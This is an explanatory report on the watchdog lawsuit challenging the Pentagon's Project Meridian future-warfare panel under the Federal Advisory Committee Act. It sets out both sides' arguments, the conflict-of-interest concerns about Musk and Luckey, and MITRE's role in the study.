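# The lawsuit over Project Meridian, the Pentagon's Musk-led panel on future warfare

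## What Project Meridian is and who is suing over it

Project Meridian is a 120-day study of future warfare that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, ordered on 30 September 2026. He chose three people from outside the government to lead it: Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX; Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the weapons company Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives. On 2 November three watchdog groups sued the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) in the federal trial court in Washington, DC. They allege that the people advising the study form a federal advisory committee, which by law must work in the open and include a fair range of views. They say this committee meets behind closed doors and is dominated by people who could profit from its advice. The Pentagon says MITRE,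 a nonprofit research contractor, is responsible for the analysis and applies safeguards against conflicts of interest. As of early December no court has decided whether the law on advisory committees covers the project or whether anyone broke it, and the study is continuing.

The two sides agree on many of the facts but disagree about the arrangement's legal status. The Pentagon published Hegseth's order, the deadline and the names of the three leaders, and the watchdogs base their case on those documents.

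### The memorandum of 30 September

Hegseth set out the project in a memorandum to the Pentagon's leadership. The three watchdogs attached it as an exhibit to Project On Government Oversight's *Complaint* (2026), which they filed jointly to open the lawsuit. The project is to study future battlefields, identify the weapons and technologies that troops will need to dominate them, and propose "actionable solutions to start developing, testing and fielding these capabilities".

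The memorandum lists five fields of technology that Hegseth believes will change how wars are fought: artificial intelligence, autonomy (machines that act without a human operator), directed energy (lasers and similar weapons), robotics and biotechnology. *Musk, Luckey and Gingrich get 120 days to map America's future wars* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the study to cover every setting in which future forces might fight, from underground to the space between the Earth and the Moon.

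It is less clear how far ahead the study should look. El Cronista's *Weapons wish list* (2026) shows that the usual figure, 10 to 20 years, comes from a Pentagon spokesperson, not from the memorandum. On the day of the announcement, Hegseth spoke more loosely of weapons that "our children and our grandchildren will need in their lifetimes", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Returns to Co-Lead Pentagon's Project Meridian on Future Warfare*.

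Hegseth has set a deadline of 28 January 2027, 120 days after the memorandum, for the panel's "finalized findings and recommendations". The Pentagon has promised to publish an unclassified report and to put secret material in classified annexes. According to El Cronista, the public report will be at most 30 pages long. That leaves little room to cover five fields of technology in every domain of war, so much of the detail may end up in the annexes.

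By Stanciuc's account of the memorandum, Hegseth also told the Joint Staff, which plans for the country's most senior officers, and every military service to be ready to connect their own research on future warfare to the project. Truthout's *Pentagon Sued Over Hegseth's New "Future of Warfare" Committee Led by Musk* describes a stronger instruction, for the services to transfer their research and plans to the group. If the services hand over their plans, executives of companies that sell to the Pentagon could learn what each service hopes to buy.

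In the speech that introduced the project, Hegseth said it was "not about developing new strategies or new policies". But the watchdogs argue in their complaint that its work affects the safety of civilians and troops, the wider economy, the future structure of the Pentagon and how the Pentagon spends its $1.5 trillion budget. Hegseth's description fits the first two steps of the task better than the third, because a proposal to start fielding a weapon is also a proposal about what the Pentagon should pay for.

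Meridian was one of six initiatives in that speech, a "State of the Force" address to junior officers and enlisted leaders at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. Another was the Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that will expand the use of drones and robotic systems across the armed forces. The Pentagon plans to establish it by 1 October 2027, according to Daily Excelsior's *Hegseth announces 6 major initiatives to transform US military* (2026). The same initiative puts the Pentagon's office for uncrewed systems in charge of Project Agincourt, a push to move the forces towards them. The project is named after the battle in which English longbowmen defeated French knights, according to Bowman (2026) in *Hegseth speech leans on culture war flashpoints*.

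### Who answers to whom

In the memorandum, Hegseth directed Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to commission the study through a partner organisation, which he did not name. The Pentagon chose MITRE after the announcement, according to Defense Daily's *Tech Execs, Former Defense Officials Picked For Pentagon's Project Meridian Future Warfare*.

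MITRE is a nonprofit company that operates federally funded research and development centers, which outside organisations run for the government under long-term contracts. MITRE manages the daily work of Project Meridian, and Michael oversees it. MITRE also invited the public to submit unclassified ideas by 12 November.

The roles of Musk, Luckey and Gingrich are less clear. Hegseth said in the speech that they would "co-lead" the project and work under Michael, but the Pentagon has described MITRE as the leader in social media posts, according to MeriTalk. MITRE announced that business leaders, policy experts and technologists will "meet regularly to inform the development of strategic recommendations for the Department". By that account, the panel has the more modest role of supplying ideas that MITRE's staff turn into a report.

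Both descriptions can be true, because a person can lead a discussion without controlling the resulting document. But neither makes clear whether the three co-leads can instruct MITRE's analysts or whether MITRE can reject their proposals. This matters for the panel's legal status because the Pentagon relies on MITRE's responsibility for the analysis, while the watchdogs rely on the Pentagon's role in creating and directing the group.

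### The panel

The best-known member is Musk, whose company SpaceX launches military satellites and provides communications through its Starlink network. Musk ran the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting operation, in the first months of President Trump's second term, then left and fell out with Trump in public. Demarest (2026) reported in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* that the two have reconciled and that Meridian is Musk's first official role advising the administration since the quarrel.

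Luckey sold the virtual-reality company Oculus VR to Facebook and in 2017 founded Anduril, which makes drones, surveillance equipment and autonomous weapons. Gingrich, a Georgia Republican, was Speaker of the House from 1995 to 1999 and has written widely on national security and technology. Hindustan Times' *Who are Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich?* points out that Gingrich, unlike Musk and Luckey, does not run a defence company. The watchdogs' complaint about conflicts of interest starts with the Pentagon contracts, worth billions of dollars, that Musk's and Luckey's companies hold.

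Hegseth promised that "senior leaders, hand-picked private sector leaders, and subject matter experts" would join the three, in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *'Best Minds'?*. The members whom the Pentagon then announced fall into a few groups:

- **Technology and manufacturing executives.** Safra Catz of the software company Oracle is one. Others come from Saronic Technologies, which builds autonomous ships, the manufacturer Hadrian Automation, and Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots.
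- **Investors** with money in other defence companies.
- **Former officials and officers.** Several held senior defence posts in the first Trump administration, and one led Army Futures Command, the part of the US Army responsible for modernising it.

Accounts differ on whether the panel has 21 or 22 members. El Cronista counts 21 and says that, according to the lawsuit, 19 are from the private sector. A news article in Drudge Retort's *Lawsuit Says Pentagon's Warfare Panel Lacks Transparency* describes the panel as the three co-leads and "nineteen others", which makes 22. Since both accounts use the number 19, it seems likely that one of them confused the private-sector members with the members who are not co-leads. The total of 21 is safer because El Cronista pairs it with a breakdown from the lawsuit, but it remains provisional.

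The 19 private-sector members may not all be company executives, since the count may well include retired generals or former officials who now work in business. Even so, very few members seem to come from outside the private sector, although Hegseth had also spoken of drawing on universities and policy institutes.

Reports also differ on the date of the first meeting, with some giving 30 September and others 1 October. These appear to be two separate meetings. Hegseth said in the speech that the first meeting would follow immediately, in a secure facility for classified information, and Demarest describes it as a meeting of the project's leadership. A caption in Defense Daily's *Federal Watchdogs File Project Meridian Lawsuit* says a Pentagon photograph from the next day, 1 October, shows what the Pentagon called the first meeting of the full board.

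According to the complaint, the panel had met at least twice before the watchdogs sued. Common Dreams' *Lawsuit Targets Secretive Musk-Led Pentagon Panel Over 'Enormous Potential Conflicts of Interest'* reports that both meetings took place at the Pentagon and that officials have not released a list of attendees or an account of the discussions. If the leadership's session on 30 September took place at Quantico, where Hegseth had just spoken, it would be separate from those two.

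### The plaintiffs and the defendants

All three plaintiffs are nonprofits in Washington, each with a different interest in the project. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) investigates the conduct of public officials. It regularly uses openness laws, including FACA, to obtain government records, which it publishes.

Public Citizen has campaigned on consumer protection and corporate accountability since 1971, and it now also works on Pentagon spending and AI weapons. It has warned of an arms race in these weapons and of the danger to civilians, and it doubts that expensive high-tech systems will perform as well as their backers expect.

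The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) has the closest connection to the subject. It began in 1981 as the Project on Military Procurement and became known for exposing wasteful Pentagon purchases, including $436 hammers and $7,600 coffee makers. Since 2012 it has run the Center for Defense Information, which presses the Pentagon to buy technology that works and is worth the money. The plaintiffs single out the expertise of POGO's William Hartung, who has written three books on defence contracting.

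That background matters legally because plaintiffs in federal court must show that the conduct they challenge harms them in particular. The watchdogs claim that the Pentagon is denying them information they would use and pass on to the public. They also claim that one of them has relevant expertise and a point of view that no announced member of the panel shares. The passage on Hartung suggests that this group is POGO.

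CREW and Public Citizen also sued under the same law in January 2025 over Musk's role at DOGE, filing two of the three such lawsuits that Lawfare described. Public Citizen dropped its case that March, saying it wanted to concentrate on other DOGE litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Union, Groups Drop DOGE Lawsuit Based on Federal Advisory Law*.

The defendants in the new case are the Department of Defense, Hegseth and Michael. The watchdogs are suing the two men in their official capacity, so the claims concern their use of their offices, not their personal liability. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) notes that Musk is not a defendant. Neither are Luckey, Gingrich or MITRE.

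The watchdogs chose these defendants because only the Pentagon can carry out what they want. They are asking the court to strike down Hegseth's memorandum, stop the panel's work until the Pentagon complies with the law, and bar the Pentagon from acting on any advice the panel gives in the meantime. Judge Amy Berman Jackson has ordered that the project's records be preserved but has not yet ruled on whether the law applies.

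### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 to regulate groups of outsiders who advise the executive branch. A committee that falls under the Act needs a public charter that sets out its purpose and structure. It must open its meetings and records to the public, subject to exemptions, and its membership must be fairly balanced. In a 2021 decision that the watchdogs quote, the federal appeals court in Washington explained that these rules exist so that the public can see who is advising the government and take part, and because informal committees might exert "improper or one-sided influence" on its decisions. In that case, a veterans' group had sued over three private citizens who, according to ProPublica's *Veterans Group Sues to Block VA Shadow Rulers*, were shaping policy and appointments at the Department of Veterans Affairs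 without holding any official position there. Officials may take advice from people with money at stake, but if those people form an advisory committee under the Act and no exemption applies, the officials must let the public watch and make sure that other views are represented.

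## The watchdogs' case

In their 37-page complaint, Project On Government Oversight, CREW and Public Citizen mainly argue that the group is an advisory committee subject to FACA because the Pentagon created it, drew most of its members from outside the government and asked it for recommendations. They say the Pentagon skipped the steps that FACA requires, so the group may not give advice until the Pentagon has taken them.

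The argument depends heavily on whether the court decides that Project Meridian is an advisory committee, because otherwise the lack of a charter and the closed meetings break no rule in FACA. If the court decides that it is one, much of the rest depends on facts that are easy to check, such as whether a public notice exists.

### From Hegseth's memorandum to FACA

The watchdogs call Project Meridian a "prototypical advisory committee" and rely mainly on Hegseth's words to show it. In his memorandum, he gave the project a task and a deadline, and described the participants as "top technologists, innovators, business leaders, policy makers, and national security experts". In his speech, he called the private-sector members "hand-picked", as Common Dreams reported. He did not say who picked them, but the Pentagon announced the names, which suggests that it had at least approved them.

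FACA exempts groups made up entirely of permanent federal employees, but including Musk, Luckey and Gingrich would be enough to take the panel outside that exemption. The law covers groups that an agency sets up to get advice, and Hegseth asked for "findings and recommendations".

The watchdogs also dispute the Pentagon's main defence, that MITRE is responsible for the analysis. Scott Amey of POGO said in Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026) that the Pentagon was presenting the project as "some kind of contractor-like service". He said the memorandum does not describe the committee's work that way.

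The memorandum supports the watchdogs' case but doesn't settle it, because Hegseth also ordered a partner organisation to carry out the study. The watchdogs do not mention MITRE in the opening summary of their complaint, and they treat "Project Meridian" as the name of a committee. The Pentagon could reply that it is the name of a study, and that the panel is a group of people MITRE consults. The watchdogs therefore need to show that the Pentagon created or controls the panel itself, not only the study. In the veterans' case they quote, a court found that the plaintiff had not plausibly alleged either, according to a summary by the legal database Midpage.

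The watchdogs start with stronger evidence than the veterans' group did. Courthouse News' *Veterans Group Sues for Reports on ‘Mar-a-Lago Committee’* describes how that group inferred that a committee existed from a presidential news conference, emails that journalists had obtained and a statement by the three men involved. The defence secretary announced Project Meridian himself and published its deadline.

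Some of the watchdogs' public statements go further than their legal argument. In CREW's *New lawsuit challenges Hegseth’s illegal "Future of Warfare" committee* (2026), its president, Donald Sherman, said the Pentagon is "legally barred from getting advice in secret, by defense contractors". FACA contains no such general ban. Officials can talk privately to a contractor, contractors can sit on advisory committees, and agencies may lawfully close some committee meetings. The complaint makes a narrower claim, that this group "cannot lawfully provide critical military advice" without public participation and a balanced membership.

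### What the Pentagon should have done before the panel met

Congress wrote FACA to make starting a committee laborious, because it thought the government had too many committees and wanted agencies to create new ones only when they were essential. An agency head who sets up a committee without an instruction from Congress or the president must complete several steps before it meets.

One is to consult the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees advisory committees across the government. The head of the agency creating the committee must formally decide that it is in the public interest, and the consultation brings in officials who have no stake in the project. They can ask, for example, whether an existing committee could do the work. The watchdogs allege that the Pentagon never consulted the GSA, according to a news article excerpted by Drudge Retort.

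The agency must also publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, announcing the planned committee and explaining why the agency thinks it is needed. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s New Project Slammed as Brazen Self-Dealing* reports the watchdogs' claim that the Pentagon published no notice, depriving the public of a chance to review the plan and comment on it. Hegseth did announce the project in a speech, but a speech does not give the public a way to comment, and he gave it on the day the project's leaders were due to meet.

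FACA then requires a charter that states the committee's objectives, its duties, the official to whom it reports, its expected cost, how often it will meet and when it will end. The watchdogs allege that the Pentagon filed no charter. Of the alleged omissions, this one probably matters most to their case, because under FACA a new committee may not meet or take any action until the agency files the charter with the congressional committees that oversee the agency. A charter would also have had to explain what the panel does and whom it advises, which the Pentagon's and MITRE's descriptions of the project leave unclear.

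To keep a group of outsiders from running itself, FACA also requires a designated federal officer, a government employee who approves each meeting and its agenda, attends, and can end the meeting if the public interest requires it. Plaintiffs in one of the 2025 lawsuits over DOGE listed this among FACA's requirements, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Lentini v. Department of Government Efficiency*. It is less prominent in the Meridian case, where the alleged omissions listed in MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance* do not include a missing officer. The Pentagon could point out that Emil Michael oversees the project, but general oversight of a study is looser than having an official at each meeting who can end it.

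The law also imposes duties once a committee is running. According to MeriTalk, the watchdogs allege that the Pentagon has published no meeting notices or records, has kept the public out and has given no written justification for closing the meetings. They also say that the membership is not fairly balanced. In a later press release, POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders* (2026), they described this as a failure to comply with "virtually every major requirement" of the law.

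The allegations about the notice and the charter are the easiest to test, because both documents are meant to be public. If they existed, the Pentagon could end that part of the dispute by producing them. Its public defence has instead relied on MITRE's role. The timing also supports the watchdogs. Hegseth signed the memorandum on 30 September and the full board met the next day, so the Pentagon would have had to finish the consultation, the notice and the charter before anyone outside had heard of the project. Pentagon officials probably never treated the panel as a FACA committee. They may have overlooked the law, or believed that an arrangement with MITRE fell outside it.

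The plaintiffs in the DOGE case that CREW helped to bring made similar allegations. They said DOGE had no charter, no clearly defined purpose and no balance of views, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Public Health Association v. Office of Management and Budget*. They also had to argue that DOGE was set up to give advice from outside the government. The watchdogs suing over Meridian don't have to make part of that argument, because Hegseth asked for advice in writing.

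### What harm each group claims

To have standing to sue, plaintiffs must show that they have a harm of their own, that the defendant caused it, and that the court can do something about it. The US Constitution limits the courts to real disputes between parties, so a citizen cannot sue just because they believe an agency is breaking the law. When there are several plaintiffs, only one needs standing for each claim.

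CREW alleges that it was injured by not receiving the panel's records, which the Pentagon owes the public if FACA covers the panel. Public Citizen makes much the same claim.

Courts have accepted this kind of injury for decades. In 1989 the Supreme Court allowed Public Citizen itself to pursue a FACA claim over the American Bar Association's private advice on judicial nominees. It held that a group is injured enough to sue when it is refused information that FACA might entitle it to see. Public Citizen lost the case because the justices decided FACA did not cover the bar association's committee.

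The watchdogs have a strong argument for standing to seek records, despite the objection that they have lost nothing if FACA does not apply. Government lawyers raised that objection in *VoteVets Action Fund v. United States Department of Veterans Affairs*, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected it. The court found that the veterans' group had standing but dismissed its complaint for failing to state a valid claim. When deciding standing, judges generally assume that the plaintiff has read the law correctly and leave the question of whether it has for later.

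Their claim about closed meetings is a little easier to challenge. In a brief in *EPIC v Drone Advisory Committee* (2018), a case brought by a privacy group, government lawyers argued that the group had no "particularized injury" from closed meetings. Such an objection rests on the idea that closed meetings exclude everyone equally, so a group that never tried to attend has the same grievance as the rest of the public. The watchdogs can answer that nobody could ask to attend meetings that the Pentagon had not announced. They could also fall back on seeking the records, which would show much of what happened at the meetings.

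POGO claims it was also injured by the exclusion of its point of view. To show that POGO has something to contribute, the watchdogs cite in the complaint the career of William Hartung, who specialises in the economics of military spending and alternative approaches to national security. He previously directed defence policy projects at the Center for International Policy and the New America Foundation. Someone with that background would probably have something to offer a panel whose advice could affect what the Pentagon buys.

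On 29 October, before it sued, POGO also wrote to ask the Pentagon to appoint an independent expert on government accountability to the panel, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Hit With Explosive Pentagon Lawsuit Over Elon Musk's Role* (2026). POGO argued that too few members were concerned with protecting taxpayers and overseeing defence spending. The letter helps POGO's case because it turns a general complaint about the panel into a specific request.

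The letter is weaker as proof of a refusal. POGO sent it on a Thursday and sued the following Monday, which gave the Pentagon one full working day to reply. POGO may have written it partly with the lawsuit in mind. Public Citizen's co-presidents similarly asked Trump's transition team to appoint them to DOGE before their DOGE lawsuit, according to a Public Citizen press release. This is not improper, but a request that the government had ignored for months would be stronger evidence.

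A larger difficulty for POGO is that the fair balance requirement concerns the range of views on a committee and does not entitle any particular organisation to a seat. The Pentagon could satisfy POGO's complaint by appointing a different critic of military spending. POGO's claim is also more urgent than the claim about records. CREW could still use the panel's documents after January, but a seat on the panel, or an ally there, would be of little use once the report is finished.

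### The argument about AI weapons

In their complaint, the watchdogs argue that the panel lacks balance because it has "no countervailing voices" to make sure that its advice weighs the public risks and costs of relying on AI and other new technologies "to drive military action". They add that appointing people from outside the industry has not supplied the missing view, because some members with no financial stake are "dedicated to aggressive military action". The Daily Beast reports that they cite Gingrich as an example of a member without a financial interest who does not provide balance, because of his Republican past and closeness to Trump.

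Public Citizen, which also warns of an arms race and civilian deaths, objects that money spent on AI weapons is unavailable for anything else. It doubts the effectiveness of some high-tech weapons, including the Golden Dome, a proposed missile-defence system. When the groups sued, its co-president, Robert Weissman, predicted that Musk and Luckey would recommend "more spending, much more spending, on more AI-enabled weaponry", which he said would make the world more dangerous and take money from domestic needs. POGO's interim director, Isabel Munilla, later pointed to self-interest, saying that companies "selling autonomous AI weapons systems" were helping to write advice on how to spend taxpayers' money.

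Weissman's prediction is plausible. Luckey said in 2025 that Anduril planned to build large numbers of cruise missiles, fighter jets and other AI-powered weapons, as Common Dreams reported, and other members run companies that make robots and autonomous ships. But if the panel recommends more AI weapons, that will not prove its membership was the cause. Hegseth had already made AI and autonomy part of the project's task and asked for ways to start fielding new weapons. Given the same instructions, engineers with no financial stake might well recommend buying more of these systems too.

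A different membership could change the conditions attached to the panel's advice. A specialist in the laws of war might ask for limits on when a weapon can select its own targets. A budget analyst might ask for evidence from realistic tests before the Pentagon places large orders. The watchdogs' best argument is that nobody on the panel has the job of raising such questions, which applies even if the panel's conclusions are right.

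This argument is in some tension with the claim about an excluded viewpoint, which in the complaint's summary appears to be POGO's alone, even though Public Citizen has the most developed position on AI weapons. POGO mostly objects to waste, unsafe weapons and technology that does not work, and those objections fit a study of what to buy rather well. Public Citizen's position is further from the panel's task. Along with other groups, it has urged the Pentagon to rule out autonomous weapons in Replicator, an earlier drone programme, and Weissman said then that the United States should commit never to deploy "killer robots", as Common Dreams reported. The Pentagon could argue that a study of which future weapons to field does not need a member who opposes a whole class of them, but it would have more trouble making that argument about someone who wants proof that the weapons work.

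### What the watchdogs want the court to order

FACA does not specify who may sue when an agency ignores it, so the watchdogs are suing under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law for challenging federal agency decisions. This avoids an objection that government lawyers raised in the 2018 drone case, that a court had no jurisdiction over claims brought directly under FACA. The watchdogs target Hegseth's memorandum because the APA allows courts to set aside agency decisions, and the memorandum is the clearest one at issue.

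According to the complaint and MeriTalk's account of it, they ask the court to:

- declare the memorandum and the related decisions that established Project Meridian unlawful, and cancel them;
- stop the panel from meeting, advising federal agencies or doing any other committee business until it complies with FACA;
- make the Pentagon publish a charter and open the panel's meetings and records as FACA requires;
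- order the Pentagon to preserve the project's records and release them to the public;
- forbid the Pentagon to accept or act on any recommendations that the panel produces while it is breaking the law.

The Pentagon could meet most of these demands without abandoning the study. It could consult the GSA, publish a notice, file a charter and add members with other views. When they sued, CREW and POGO said the committee must be dissolved "unless and until" that happens, and Munilla called for "independent public interest representatives" to join it. The watchdogs are not asking the judge to choose those people. But the deadline is 28 January, so even a temporary stop could prevent the panel from finishing on time.

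The watchdogs' most ambitious request is to bar the Pentagon from using the panel's advice. FACA forbids a committee to act before its charter is filed, which gives the watchdogs a direct basis for asking the court to halt the work, but it has no equally explicit rule about advice already given. The watchdogs still have a practical reason to seek such an order. Without it, the Pentagon could keep the panel running until January, take its recommendations and comply with the law afterwards, too late to affect the result.

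The watchdogs asked the court on 16 November for a quick ruling on the law without a trial, and for an order to protect the records in the meantime, IBTimes UK reported.

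## The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon made its main public defence of Project Meridian in early October, about a month before the watchdogs sued. In *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (2026), an NPR report carried by WXXI News, a spokesperson said that MITRE was responsible for the study's analysis and recommendations and would guard against conflicts of interest. Officials have said little since the lawsuit. MeriTalk reported that one declined to discuss the case because the department does not comment on pending litigation. News reports describe only one government argument in court, which concerns record-keeping rather than whether FACA covers the panel. The Pentagon's legal answer to the watchdogs' central claim therefore still has to be partly inferred from what officials said in the autumn.

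### Hegseth's reasons for the study

In his memorandum, Hegseth wrote that advances in artificial intelligence, robotics and the other fields would together "profoundly alter the character of warfare". To stay dominant, he argued, the United States must anticipate the conditions of future wars and "act decisively to develop the tools" for them. Major weapons programmes often take a decade or more to deliver equipment to troops, so the Pentagon is already choosing much of what its forces will have in the late 2030s. If it waits until a technology has proved itself in another country's war, it may start too late to catch up.

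Luckey made a similar argument to Axios, saying that participants should think about the conflicts of 2030, 2050 and even 2100, and about what the country should build now to avoid them or have the advantage in them, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Маск повертається до кола Трампа для дослідження війни в Пентагоні*, a summary in Ukrainian. The Pentagon's own horizon of 10 to 20 years is easier to defend, because engineers can say something useful about which current prototypes might be in service by 2040, but nobody has much basis for choosing weapons for 2100.

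A senior official at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned whether the Pentagon needed the project. The official told NPR anonymously that many people had been thinking about the subject for a while and that it was unclear what a new task force would add. A former Pentagon official, also speaking anonymously, was less troubled by the overlap. This official said the Pentagon and the services always have numerous efforts under way to study future war, and all of them will probably feed into Meridian. That fits Hegseth's instruction to the services to be ready to connect their research to the project. The former official's argument reasonably answers the charge of duplication, but it does not explain why outside executives should lead the work of combining those efforts.

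Hegseth's claim that the study will not develop strategy or policy supports his choice of members. If the study only has to identify useful weapons, it most needs people who know what the technology can do. An engineer can judge whether a laser could destroy a drone at a useful distance, but judging whether the country should rely on such weapons, or what it should give up to pay for them, takes other kinds of knowledge.

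But the Pentagon's own description of the study is broader than that. The spokesperson told NPR that it would examine "technologies and operational concepts". An operational concept is a plan for how forces will fight, such as whether to send a few crewed aircraft or hundreds of cheap drones, and such choices are close to strategy. The distinction also does little to exempt the panel from FACA, which has no general exception for technical subjects. It could be more useful to the Pentagon in arguing that the panel is fairly balanced, because under the law a committee's balance depends on the job it has to do.

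### The argument for using industry experts

Private companies have developed much of the technology that Meridian is studying, often with investors' money. Their staff know things that a Pentagon analyst may learn late or not at all, such as which designs failed, how quickly a factory can raise production and what a component will cost in bulk. This practical knowledge matters because Hegseth asked for recommendations that the Pentagon can begin to act on. Some officials who worry about conflicts of interest still told Politico that Musk and Luckey could help generate useful ideas, according to OBOZ.UA's *У США стривожені, що Маск знову отримає вплив на військовий сектор*, a Ukrainian summary of Politico's reporting.

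The Pentagon can also point to precedent. For decades, its leaders under presidents of both parties have brought in outside experts to speed up military technology, OBOZ.UA reported, and the GAO official agreed that federal task forces with industry leaders are common. But some of the best-known examples also help the watchdogs. In 2016 the Pentagon created the Defense Innovation Board as a chartered advisory committee under FACA and put Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, in charge. The Pentagon therefore got advice from a technology executive with large business interests while following the law that the watchdogs say it ignored this time.

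The Pentagon could also defend its choice of companies for the panel. Digi24's *Elon Musk se întoarce la Washington*, a Romanian summary of New York Times reporting, says that traditional contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Raytheon are largely absent. The Pentagon could argue that these companies already have plenty of ways to reach it, and that a study of new kinds of warfare should hear from newer firms. According to the same report, the members largely share Hegseth's wish for a more agile military that relies more on autonomous technology. Such a panel may be good at working out how to implement his plans, but it is less likely to tell him that they are mistaken.

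The former Pentagon official also told NPR that conflicts of interest are less of a concern when someone sits on a panel whose recommendations Congress can accept or reject than when someone writes the requirement for a weapon and then bids to build it. Meridian's report will not award any contracts. For a member's company to benefit, Hegseth would have to adopt a recommendation, the services would have to turn it into a programme, Congress would have to fund it and the company would have to win the work.

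This is probably the best argument for tolerating some self-interest on the panel, and it is strongest for recommendations that would need large new programmes. It is weaker where the Pentagon can act within its existing budget, because Congress may have little chance to reject a particular idea. The panel's findings go to Hegseth, and Congress might see the details of some proposals only in classified annexes. Early advice can also narrow later choices. If the report recommends a type of drone that only two or three companies can build, one of them will win even a fair competition.

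### What the Pentagon says MITRE does

The institutional defence rests mainly on the October statement to NPR, in which the spokesperson said that MITRE would "evaluate all inputs with technical rigor" while applying "appropriate conflict-of-interest and information safeguards". Reports by Digi24 and OBOZ.UA suggest that The New York Times and Politico received statements in nearly the same words, so this seems to have been the department's settled position.

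This defence relies heavily on the word "inputs", which implies that whatever Musk or Luckey contributes is material for MITRE's analysts to assess, like research from the services or a suggestion from the public. On that view, which fits MITRE's own announcement, the co-leads have no more formal power over the report than any other expert MITRE consults.

MITRE began in 1958, with a core of engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to work on a computerised air-defence system for the US Air Force. It now runs several federally funded research and development centers, which the government uses for long-term research needs that neither its own staff nor an ordinary contractor could meet as well.

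The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for purchasing, has long set special terms for them. A center gets more access than a normal contractor to the government's sensitive data and to other companies' confidential information. In return, it must:

- work in the public interest, with objectivity and independence;
- stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, meaning business interests that could bias its work;
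- disclose its affairs fully to the agency that sponsors it;
- not use its privileged access to compete with private companies.

These terms suit a study such as Meridian. A drone maker that would never show its designs to a rival might show them to MITRE, which does not sell drones. MITRE's chief executive, Mark Peters, called it a "neutral, trusted intermediary" between government, industry and universities in ExecutiveBiz's *MITRE CEO Mark Peters Interview on the Role of FFRDCs*. Peters has also argued that such centers can test new capabilities under realistic conditions and provide independent evidence for deciding whether to adopt them, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Mark Peters on Realigning S&T Orgs With National Missions*. If an executive on the panel overstated what an autonomous aircraft could do, MITRE's analysts would be well placed to notice. But they are unlikely to run many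 new tests in 120 days, so they will probably rely mostly on existing evidence, some of it from the companies themselves.

### How far MITRE's independence goes

The rules do much more to protect MITRE's independence from weapons companies than from the Pentagon. Peters said in the interview that MITRE works "at the direction of the federal government". Emil Michael's office, the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, oversees Meridian and is also the main sponsor of MITRE's defence research center. A sponsor sets the center's tasks, pays for them and reviews its performance before renewing the agreement. The office's web page, *MITRE*, describes the company with the phrases "objective insights" and "public interest obligation", but these are aspirations, not a contract term that would let MITRE overrule its client.

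MITRE's analysts may still be honest about which technologies work, but they would find it harder to conclude that Hegseth had asked the wrong question, or that the three leaders he publicly chose had little to offer. In the same interview, Peters also called the push for commercial technology and faster adoption "warranted and overdue", and said that progress would be real when innovations consistently became programmes of record, which are established programmes with their own funding in the defence budget. Many people in defence share that view, and holding it doesn't bias MITRE towards any company, but MITRE's leadership and most of the panel do start from similar assumptions.

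More basically, the rules on independence apply to MITRE as the operator of a research center and do not remove the financial interests of the people it consults. Musk owns the same stake in SpaceX whether he advises MITRE or Hegseth. The Pentagon's defence therefore depends on the extra safeguards the spokesperson mentioned, which officials have not publicly explained. Officials involved in the project told The New York Times that they would manage conflicts so that members could not exploit their positions, according to Digi24. The GAO official was slightly more specific, telling NPR that participants are "supposed to sign" safeguards to keep them away from procurement. That does not confirm that anyone on the panel has signed them.

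The Pentagon did not respond to NPR's questions about Musk's and Luckey's possible conflicts of interest. It also did not disclose whether the two men were special government employees or contractors, which affects the ethics rules they must follow. Anduril and Musk's company SpaceXAI did not respond to NPR either.

The safeguards may well exist, because MITRE regularly handles confidential information from competing companies and needs procedures for doing so. It could, for example, keep members from seeing rivals' data, or require them to leave discussions of products that their companies make. But the co-leads' companies work in several of the fields that Hegseth asked the panel to study. If MITRE applied the second measure strictly, Musk and Luckey might have to miss many of the discussions for which Hegseth chose them.

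### The public call for ideas

MITRE's invitation for public submissions partly answers the complaint that only insiders have a say. A small company with no seat on the panel, or a critic of autonomous weapons, could send an argument to the people writing the report. The invitation closed on 12 November, 77 days before the report's deadline, which left analysts enough time to read the submissions and use the good ones.

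In the invitation, MITRE said that taking part would bring no advantage in current or future government purchasing, IBTimes UK reported. This is a sensible promise to companies that send in ideas, since it means that a submission is not a bid and that companies that don't submit will not lose out. It does less to answer the concern about the panel's members, who could benefit without any formal preference by learning early what the Pentagon wants or by persuading it that it needs what they already make.

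The invitation also offered less participation than FACA provides for, because people who submitted papers could not see what the panel's members said in their meetings and so could not respond to it. Still, the Pentagon could reasonably cite the invitation as evidence that it did not set out to exclude the public from the study entirely.

### What the government has argued in court, and what it could argue

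The government's lawyers opposed an order to preserve the project's records, arguing that officials had already promised to keep them, but Judge Jackson issued the order. Neither Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* nor IBTimes UK reports the government's position on the main legal question. The lack of a fuller reply is not a sign of a weak case, because federal defendants normally have 60 days after the government is served to answer a complaint. That would put the deadline in early January at the earliest, although the watchdogs' request for a quick ruling could bring out the government's arguments sooner.

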